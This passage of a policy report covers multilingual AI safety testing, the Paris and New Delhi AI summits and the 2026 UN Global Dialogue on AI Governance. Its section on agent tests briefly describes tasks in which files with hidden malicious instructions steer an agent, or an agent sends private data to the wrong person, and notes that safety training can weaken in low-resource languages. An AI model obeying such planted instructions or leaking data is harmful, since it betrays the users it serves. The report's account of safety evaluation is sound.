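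The Telugu scores may overstate how safe the models are. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and many answers had nothing to do with the question. The annotator often marked these irrelevant answers as harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. Poor ability in a language can therefore make a model look safe. In a similar failure in the Kiswahili results, a model was asked what to do after someone had hacked an online tax account, and it explained how to view the account's transactions.

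The third test examined agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The test added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions, or in which it could easily make a careless mistake, such as sending private information to the wrong person.

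Annotators passed an average of 46% of one agent's attempts and 23% of the other's. An agent also failed if it refused or bungled an innocent task, so a failure does not necessarily mean that it caused harm. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the two agents did better in English, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages. The institutes ran each combination only once, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

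The scoring showed a clearer language gap. Two judge models disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automatic judges make large tests cheap, so proper testing costs the most in the languages with the least evidence.

The United States helped lead the pilot and remains a member of the network, but it is not listed as a participant in the other two tests. The models in the first two tests date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026.

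### A medical phrase that an English test would miss

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a failure of this kind in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A pregnant woman whose waters break may need urgent care, but Sibande said that in some African languages the usual expression for this literally means that she has thrown away water.

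Suppose a woman types that expression into a health chatbot two months before her baby is due. If the model takes her words literally, it may tell her how to save water. If an English test asked the same model what to do when someone's waters break early, it would probably answer correctly that she should go to a hospital at once.

Translating the English question might not expose the problem. A translation program might render "waters" and "broken" word for word, producing a sentence no speaker would use, and the testers would still not know how the model responds to the real expression. The language test's scoring rules would not help much either, because they mainly cover whether an answer encourages or enables harm, and advice about saving water does neither. To catch the error, a speaker of the language would have to write the question, and someone with medical knowledge would have to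 check the answer.

Machine translation has already produced errors this serious. According to a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Orembo cites, machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides."

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can also become less effective when people prompt models in languages with little training data.

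### Can the safety agenda see African harms?

Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, argues that the global safety agenda measures what models can do and overlooks what happens when institutions use them. Her examples are credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, digital identity schemes that people cannot refuse, automated welfare decisions with no appeal, and medical translation that fails in an untested language. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause such harm where courts and regulators are weak. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) likewise argues that general global frameworks often miss local dangers.

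Orembo describes the institutes as occupied with weapons, cyberattack and deception, but their joint tests also cover everyday harms such as fraud and privacy violations. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, on topics such as phishing and impersonation.

Still, the tests cover little of what she has in mind. Ten tasks are about 6% of the agent test. Kiswahili was the only African language in either safety test, though Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages. It was a sensible first choice because people use it across several East African countries. But neither test had a category for health, so the tests would probably have missed even the medical translation error, the example closest to the institutes' methods.

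Testing in more languages would not reveal the harms in Orembo's other examples. To find out whether a lender's software excludes market traders, an investigator needs the lender's records and access to rejected applicants, which a regulator can get more easily than a laboratory with a set of prompts. "Cannot see" is therefore too strong for language failures, which the institutes have begun to look for, but accurate for harms that depend on who uses a system and what recourse people have.

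Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 separate ones would be unrealistic. A regional institute would make good use of scarce specialists and could provide a common test for languages spoken across borders. It would also need money from governments, and Iluobe and Selvan (2026) found in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* that these governments' AI plans put development well ahead of safety. They might be persuaded by Wiaterek and colleagues, who argue that Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA spread widely because people trusted its security, and that AI services will need the same trust.

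### A research network in the Global South

On 20 February 2026, at the New Delhi summit, research and civil society organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which they call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founding partners were Digital Futures Lab from India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio from Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Other organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America joined them.

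This network does not depend on governments to set up testing bodies, unlike the institutes' network. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes soon, and that local organisations could find risks that laboratory tests miss. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the network "timely but also late".

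It announced five projects for its first year: tests of AI in multiple languages, which AI companies had also just promised in New Delhi to support; a classification of gender-related harms; guidelines for public procurement; better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs; and an assessment of whether AI health information tools help clinicians. The health project could catch errors like the one Sibande described. Procurement may matter just as much, because a health ministry buying a chatbot can demand test results in its patients' languages before it pays, whether or not its country belongs to the network.

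The network's funding is less clear. Digital Watch reports that Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and data sharing, but its summary of the launch does not name a funder for the network. Company money could speed up the projects but might also make it awkward to publish bad results about that company's products. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate instead of competing.

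The network's first large publication will be a Global South AI Safety Report on how people in these countries use AI, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks fall short. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate chair the report. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the network aims to publish the first edition before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the network has also asked for local safety infrastructure and for independent evaluation instead of reliance on companies' own reports.

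## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–2026

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. A year later India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first held in the Global South. The declarations from both summits drew many more signatures than those from Bletchley or Seoul, but they contain almost nothing about frontier risks.

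### Paris replaces safety with action

Participants came to Paris from over 100 countries. On the last day, the Élysée, the French president's office, issued the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its signatories set six priorities. One is AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", where safety is one of seven adjectives. The others are access to AI to narrow digital divides, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and cooperation on governance.

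Nine countries founded a platform for public interest AI to support shared data, computing power, audits and training. Five of them (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria) are in the Global South. Participants also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The signatories wanted a "global reflection" on AI that would include human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI.

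Frontier risks got much less space. One short paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They did not mention weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. They also did not propose levels at which frontier risks become severe, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by Paris.

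The news site Transformer obtained a 30 January draft of the Paris statement. Its article *Leaked* reported that experts considered the draft a "wasted opportunity" because it barely mentioned AI's risks. That criticism is fair on frontier risks. But the Paris signatories gave capacity building and access to computing power more room than the governments at Bletchley had, and both were among the priorities that the UN's advisers had found missing from the major initiatives.

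### 57, 58 or 61 countries

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed. The Élysée list also has 58 numbered entries for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

Climate Action reports 61 countries and the same two bodies, a total of 63, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories. Late signatures most likely explain these higher figures, since Cambodia evidently joined after the French had issued their list. The figure of 58 is the best documented because a government published the signatories' names.

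The French list also includes 15 organisations, so counting every entry as a signatory gives a total of more than 70. Most of these organisations are public or non-profit bodies, such as UNESCO and the OECD, but one is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Two opposite refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom attended the summit but refused to sign. Reuters reported that the US government did not immediately give a reason. Vice President J.D. Vance had spoken in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). An AFP story in Dawn later summarised the American position as a warning that regulation could slow innovation.

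The British government gave almost the opposite reason. HRD reported that its spokesperson said the statement offered too little of practical use on global governance. The government also wanted more on the challenge AI poses to national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told reporters that Britain would only join initiatives in its national interest.

No single revision could easily have satisfied both the British and American governments, because stronger language on governance would have made the text harder for Washington to accept. Britain's explanation for turning down the Paris statement also looks incomplete in hindsight, because a year later the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains much less on governance.

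### The summit in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit had more than 300,000 registered delegates, over 500 sessions and more than 20 heads of government, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). About 150 people had attended the Bletchley summit. S. Krishnan, the secretary of India's technology ministry, described the open attendance as a deliberate effort to democratise the event. Brookings researchers who took part found it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

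India built the agenda around people, planet and progress, and divided the preparation among seven working groups called *chakras*. It chaired every group with foreign co-chairs, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Rwanda, for example, co-chaired the group on human capital. Co-chairing is a larger role than attending the summit as a guest, because co-chairs help shape proposals months before the leaders arrive.

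The seven subjects became the seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Under each pillar, the endorsers acknowledged one or more documents or platforms that the working groups had prepared. The last column of the table compares the declaration's official text with a draft that EU governments received on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met.

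| Pillar | What the working groups prepared | Endorsers' wording | Change after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" | None |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note" | None |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | "recognize" | None |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" | One comma |
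| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons | "take note" | None |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note" | None |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" and "take note" | None |

Diplomats "take note" of a document when they want to acknowledge it without approving its contents. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable, but neither verb commits a government to do anything. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration.

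### What the frameworks offer

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to promote access to "foundational AI resources" and support local innovation. It is voluntary and non-binding. For example, a university in Dakar that wants to train a model in Wolof could cite the Charter when asking for affordable computing power, since Senegal has endorsed the declaration, but no company or government would have to provide any.

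The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of AI applications for other countries to copy, all of which already work at scale in farming, health, education or government. It may be useful even without funding, since a health ministry can learn from another's mistakes at little cost.

The Trusted AI Commons bears most directly on safety. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes it as an open repository of tools for evaluating and auditing models, including methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Its designers observed that countries broadly agree on principles of responsible AI but often lack the means to apply them. Free tools would partly help, but a government would still need chips, specialists and speakers of its languages to use them, as the safety institutes' joint tests showed. The repository had not yet opened to the public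 as of late February 2026, according to DGA Group.

The remaining frameworks cover scientific cooperation, social uses of AI, training for workers and officials, and energy efficiency. They respond to real needs, some of which had hardly featured at Bletchley. The declaration sets no budget or deadline for any of these frameworks.

### What companies promised on languages

As in Seoul, AI companies made their own promises alongside the governments' text. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI were among those that joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In the first commitment, they promised to use anonymised usage data to improve the evidence on jobs and skills.

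Under the second commitment, companies will work with governments and other organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in "under-represented languages and cultural contexts", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Companies remain free to choose their tools and methods, so different companies' results may not be comparable.

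The published wording of this promise is about the "effectiveness" of AI across languages. DGA Group describes it as a promise to extend safety testing to multilingual abilities, which is only partly the same thing. A company could keep the promise by checking whether its chatbot understands the expression for broken waters that Rachel Sibande described, without testing whether the model is easier to trick in Kiswahili or Japanese than in English.

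### The draft and the final text

The EU had to approve the declaration before the European Commission could endorse it. In mid-January the Commission announced that it would enter discussions on a text, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February officials from the member states received a draft marked "revised", the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later the Council circulated the same wording as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

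After 10 February nobody added, softened or removed any commitment on security, rights or access. The editors corrected two mistakes in one sentence of the preamble, changed "centered" to "centred", put in the comma noted above and deleted a blank space for the number of countries. They also widened the heading of the list of endorsers to cover international organisations, and left the rest of the text unchanged.

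Negotiators had therefore settled the substance at least nine days before the leaders met. The label "revised" implies at least one earlier version, and two of the headings suggest what may have changed. Carnegie's report lists working groups on "safe and trusted AI" and on "inclusion for social empowerment". In the declaration, these subjects became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

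These changes fit the account by DGA Group, which reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". It adds that the text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and attributes the softer language to "external pressure". But the consultancy does not name its sources or the governments that applied the pressure. American influence is an obvious guess, though there may have been other causes. DGA also reports that the EU withheld support from some of the summit's products because it thought they duplicated work at the UN.

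### What disappeared after Paris

The Paris statement, which India had also co-chaired, shows how far the language had moved in a year.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; work on risks to information continues | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust"; the words "safety" and "risk" do not occur |
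| Rights | Human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection | None mentioned |
| Languages | Linguistic diversity | Not mentioned |
| Access | Help developing countries to build AI capacity | Make AI resources more affordable for "all countries" |
| Companies | Avoid market concentration | Recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| United Nations | Commitment to the UN dialogue and scientific panel | Not mentioned by name |

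The New Delhi declaration has no counterpart to Bletchley's wording on human rights or Seoul's on testing across languages and cultures, so critics who complain about these omissions are right. Fortune (2026) describes the declaration as built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development", but neither adjective appears in it. The term "developing countries" is also absent, although this was the first declaration in the series led by a developing country.

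In New Delhi, linguistic diversity remained in the companies' commitment, but their governments did not make one of their own. The companies' commitment gives speakers of neglected languages some hope of better products.

### Why Washington signed

The American delegation had not changed its principles since Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who led the delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States endorsed the declaration. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation as long as it creates no binding rules or new international bodies.

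The text supports this reading. The provisions dropped after Paris include those most likely to trouble an administration with these views, such as the commitment to new UN bodies. The new wording includes respect for "national sovereignty" and for policies that "enable innovation".

India also joined Pax Silica that week, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, whose other members include Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Kingdom. Among Indian companies, Reliance promised to invest $110 billion and the Adani Group $100 billion. India therefore had good reasons, as host, to want an American signature, although there is no public evidence that it agreed to particular wording in exchange for one.

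China endorsed the declaration but sent few people to the summit. DGA Group sees the low attendance as a sign of geopolitical rivalry. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, which is a simpler explanation and may be sufficient.

### From 88 to 92 endorsers

During the summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME. The number soon passed 70 and kept rising, so accounts of the summit give different totals.

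| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| With Bangladesh | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| 24 February, with Costa Rica and Guatemala | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Official list, with Colombia | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes the minister's breakdown of the first total as 86 countries and two organisations, though its headline gives 88 countries. The second line of the table corresponds to the list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) names the three countries that had joined by 24 February. Colombia is on neither the embassy's list nor IANS's, so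 it must have joined last.

The final total of 90 countries is the highest of any summit in the series. The next table counts only states that signed in their own name and uses the same 2023 UN population figures as the earlier Bletchley count.

| Text | States | Share of UN members | Share of world population | African states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 15% | 61% | 3 | Yes | Yes |
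| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 14% | 42% | 3 | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 30% | 60% | 7 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 47% | 75% | 12 | Yes | Yes |

Paris had twice as many signatories as Bletchley but covered about the same share of the world's people, largely because the United States and the Philippines did not sign. The Paris signatories were 57 UN members, about 30% of the total, and the Vatican, which is not a member. New Delhi had more signatories than Paris and covered a larger share of the world's people.

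The weaker text plausibly explains why the United States joined the New Delhi statement, but it probably does not explain why many of the other new countries did. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, seven did not join in New Delhi, while 39 countries joined that had not signed in Paris. The newcomers include Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka, all close neighbours of India. They may well have joined because India asked them to, and nothing suggests that references to human rights or linguistic diversity had kept them from signing the Paris statement.

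### Twelve African endorsers

Lillian Nalwoga writes in an article for the African policy centre CIPESA that only 11 African countries endorsed the summit's "Impact Document". She quotes a phrase about international cooperation from the preamble of the New Delhi Declaration, so that is the document she means. The official list of endorsers includes 12 African countries: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania.

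A late signature probably does not explain the difference, because all 12 were already on the embassy's earlier list of 89 and none of the countries that joined afterwards is African. Nalwoga also gives 92 as the number of countries that attended, but that is the final number of endorsers, including the two organisations. Representatives of more than 100 countries came to New Delhi.

Her main point still holds after the correction. Twelve of Africa's 54 states, or 22%, endorsed the declaration, compared with 56% of UN members elsewhere. These 12 states have about a third of the continent's people. Twelve is the highest number of African endorsements at any of the four summits, but African participation remained far behind that of other regions.

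Nigeria, South Africa, Djibouti and the African Union Commission signed the Paris text but not the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria is the only country that signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but not in New Delhi. Neither Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, nor South Africa, the continent's only national member of the G20, endorsed the first declaration from a summit in the Global South.

Nalwoga suggests that organisers may not have consulted Africans enough, or that the agenda may not have matched African priorities. She reports that only two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Low attendance cannot fully explain which African countries endorsed the text, since Togo sent a minister but did not endorse it, while several countries not on her list did. None of this explains why Nigeria did not endorse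 it. Nigeria may have objected to the content, or its officials may not have finished their approval in time.

### Is lack of access the first risk?

Defenders of the New Delhi summit deny that it abandoned safety. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, disputes this account of his group's work. Nidhi Singh argues in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays on the summit, that New Delhi focused on AI's real-world effects and raised questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had neglected.

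The strongest reason for this change of agenda is that most countries' first risk is being excluded from AI. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread fear that high costs, regulation or ill-fitting systems will shut out much of the world. A country without affordable computing power may pay foreign firms for every use of the technology, lose its best engineers and have no say when a supplier changes the terms. Its government can reasonably put these problems ahead of the risk of a model escaping human control.

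Defenders can also point out that a declaration does not have to cover everything governments do about AI, and that work on frontier risks continued elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi, and the safety institutes went on testing models. According to DGA Group, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events, though rarely in the speeches of political and business leaders.

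But a summit can put access first and still address risk. The Paris signatories had combined access with safety, human rights and linguistic diversity in two pages. Access also increases exposure to harm from deployed systems. For example, a clinic can receive bad advice after it installs a cheap chatbot that nobody has tested in the local language. Wider access is therefore a reason for more testing and better ways to complain, but the declaration leaves testing to voluntary tools and does not mention complaints.

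A more damaging objection is that the text does little for access itself. Ramya Chandrasekhar and Renata Ávila support open, shared technology and welcomed the summit's attention to it, but in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (2026) they find no concrete commitment to pay for it. They contrast the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as the one between the United States and India, which in their account oblige governments to ease data flows and protect trade secrets but contain no real commitments to transfer technology. If they are right, governments are bound by the terms that favour the leading companies but not by those that favour everyone else.

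They also warn of "commonswashing", in which companies praise shared resources while taking more from them than they give back. A small country might pay to collect text in its languages, only for foreign companies to use that text for free in products the country then has to buy. Open resources can still help such a country, because anyone may adapt an open model and run it locally. How much the country gains depends on whether its developers can afford the computing power to do so.

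DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) adds that the New Delhi summit created no means of enforcement. This is hardly surprising for a text that imposes no duties, and following up on the promises may matter more. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could ask whether the Trusted AI Commons is open, who uses it, and how many languages the companies have tested.

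Funding would be an even better measure of whose risks the summits represented. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to United Nations in India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address*. He proposed a target of $3 billion, less than 3% of what Reliance alone had promised to invest. The summit declaration does not mention the fund.

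## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The host of each AI summit decided whom to invite, but in September 2024 UN member states agreed to create a forum on AI that every state could attend by right. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended but did not negotiate a text.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

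In 2024, governments agreed to set up the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation that the General Assembly annexed to its Pact for the Future. They left the design of both bodies for later. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations in New York. According to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), consultations with member states took place in January and February 2025, with a separate session for companies, academics and civil society. Several drafts followed, and on 26 August the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. This shows only that no government insisted on a vote, although the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific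 Panel* (2025) presents it as a sign of broad support.

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), creates the 40-member panel and an annual Dialogue of up to two days, where governments and "all relevant stakeholders" discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The stated aims are to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Safe AI is one of seven subjects listed under those aims, alongside capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. The Bletchley meeting, by contrast, was about safety and had development as one theme.

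Under the draft of 17 July (UN, 2025), a month before adoption, diplomats would have held "negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on priorities for AI governance. Companies and civil society groups could also have endorsed the declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue instead hold "consultations to agree on common understandings". Governments may therefore still agree on a joint text in 2027, but it would probably carry less weight than a declaration.

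### The exclusion of military AI

The resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". This limit became stricter during the negotiations. An early UN draft used the phrase only to describe the Compact. The UN draft of 24 June applied it to the resolution, and the July draft extended it to everything the two bodies would do.

The boundary can be hard to draw. Delegates may discuss an attack in which criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, but if an army's hackers use the same model against the same hospital, any government can object that the subject is outside the mandate.

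The General Assembly left military AI out of the Dialogue, even though every UN member could take part in the negotiations. Underrepresentation, which the UN's advisers had blamed for the absence of armed conflict from major AI initiatives, therefore does not explain this omission. Governments may have preferred to keep the subject in the separate forums that deal with weapons, or to keep their armed forces out of the discussion. According to Brookings, Secretary-General António Guterres still renewed his call in Geneva for controls on autonomous weapons.

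### What governments wanted

The drafts do not show which government asked for which change. Later statements give a better idea of what the main participants wanted from the Dialogue, though their positions may have changed since the negotiations.

The United States wanted the UN to have no authority over AI. In July 2025, a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that opposed international bodies writing AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In New Delhi the following February, Michael Kratsios named the Dialogue among the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", as Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance* reports. He argued that focusing on speculative risks kept developing countries out of the AI economy.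 By June, a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms" but still opposed global standards.

The European Union wanted the Dialogue to rest on independent science. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), the EU warned of a "race to the bottom" and emphasized harm to children. It also said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the need to share information quickly across borders. The EU described its plans for supercomputers and a "sovereign AI ecosystem" in Europe, but it offered other countries its experience with regulation rather than money.

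The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, was mainly concerned with money. Its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". China's ambassador in Geneva spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Neither the South Centre nor the ambassador spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, but capacity building was also the first priority in governments' written submissions.

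### Choosing the themes

For each Dialogue, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs for Geneva were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions.

Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Many contributors from those regions therefore probably put safety first too. This suggests that the split is not simply between a development-minded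 South and a safety-minded North, and that a government's priorities can differ from those of its own citizens. This is only an inference, because the ranking is by type of contributor rather than by region.

The co-chairs grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes. The times in the table come from eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, converted to Geneva time.

| Theme | Subjects from the resolution | Session |
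|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | 6 July, 15:00–17:00 |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open software, data and models | 6 July, 15:00–17:00 |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility of governance approaches | 7 July, 9:00–12:00 |
| Human rights | Rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | 7 July, 9:00–12:00 |

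The consultations may have influenced this list. In April, Tammsaar said human rights would be part of all the discussions but contributors also wanted a separate theme on them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The final programme included a separate human rights theme.

Each theme had one co-chair from a government and one from outside government, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains. Candidates had to apply, and the UN asked governments to put forward a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative. Costa Rica co-chaired the safety theme with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society.

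### Three minutes each

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The Geneva programme was more varied than that, but speakers had little time. It set aside three and a half hours for governments' plenary statements. That was enough for 70 speeches of three minutes, the limit the UN had set for each delegation at a launch meeting in New York in September 2025. Governments could also sign up to speak in the thematic sessions.

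The first panel on safety had 25 minutes for five speakers. As the automatic transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* shows, the opening speakers spent much of their time on how to make different countries' AI rules compatible. To illustrate the difficulty, Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys said that an international technical standard and the EU's AI Act both call for transparency, but the standard requires a company to be able to explain its model, while the Act requires it to supply evidence such as system logs.

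Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, proposed building on the OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Japan was already comparing the G7 framework with one from Southeast Asia and had found far more common ground than gaps. This is a practical way to begin, but it means a universal forum can help spread rules that most of the countries in Geneva had no part in writing.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican co-chair, was more concerned about who produces the evidence. She said that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages testers examine. Before the 2027 Dialogue, she wanted progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual testing methods. Countries could later recognise one another's tests. For example, a small health ministry could rely on another country's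 results if someone had tested the model in the languages the ministry's patients speak.

She also repeated that 118 countries are "not meaningfully engaged" in international discussions of AI governance. The UN's advisers reached the same number in 2024, but they counted endorsements rather than measuring engagement. By the time she spoke, 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

### The co-chairs' summary

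López and Tammsaar found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
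- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

The emphasis on capacity goes further than the New Delhi declaration, which focused on access. The Cayman Islands, for example, had access to AI but could not make full use of it. At a side event in Geneva, its delegates said that AI companies had come to the country and hired foreigners because local people lacked the training.

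The four areas do not include loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or large-scale cyberattack, and neither do the recurring themes listed in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Both lists are headline findings, so the summary could still mention these risks elsewhere without presenting them as points of convergence.

Delegates raised frontier risks. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that, on the second day, several leaders warned that the top companies were moving towards AI that improves itself with less human control, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop it from crossing dangerous thresholds. According to Rebecca Finlay, the co-chair from the Partnership on AI, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

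Disagreement probably explains part of the gap between these speeches and the four areas. Almost any government can support better skills and safer products for children, but a common limit on frontier models is much harder to agree on when the country with the most leading developers rejects global standards. Governments and most other contributors had also differed on whether safety or capacity building should come first, and the four areas do not settle that question.

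Under the resolution, the co-chairs draft the summary, and governments do not have to approve it. The summary therefore does not bind governments, even politically. If a Kenyan diplomat cites its passage on computing power in a later negotiation, an American diplomat can reply that the United States never agreed to it.

But this procedure also prevented any government from vetoing the summary. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, does not mention human rights or refer to the UN by name. López and Tammsaar could include both without US approval. A text that all 193 members had to accept might have been weaker.

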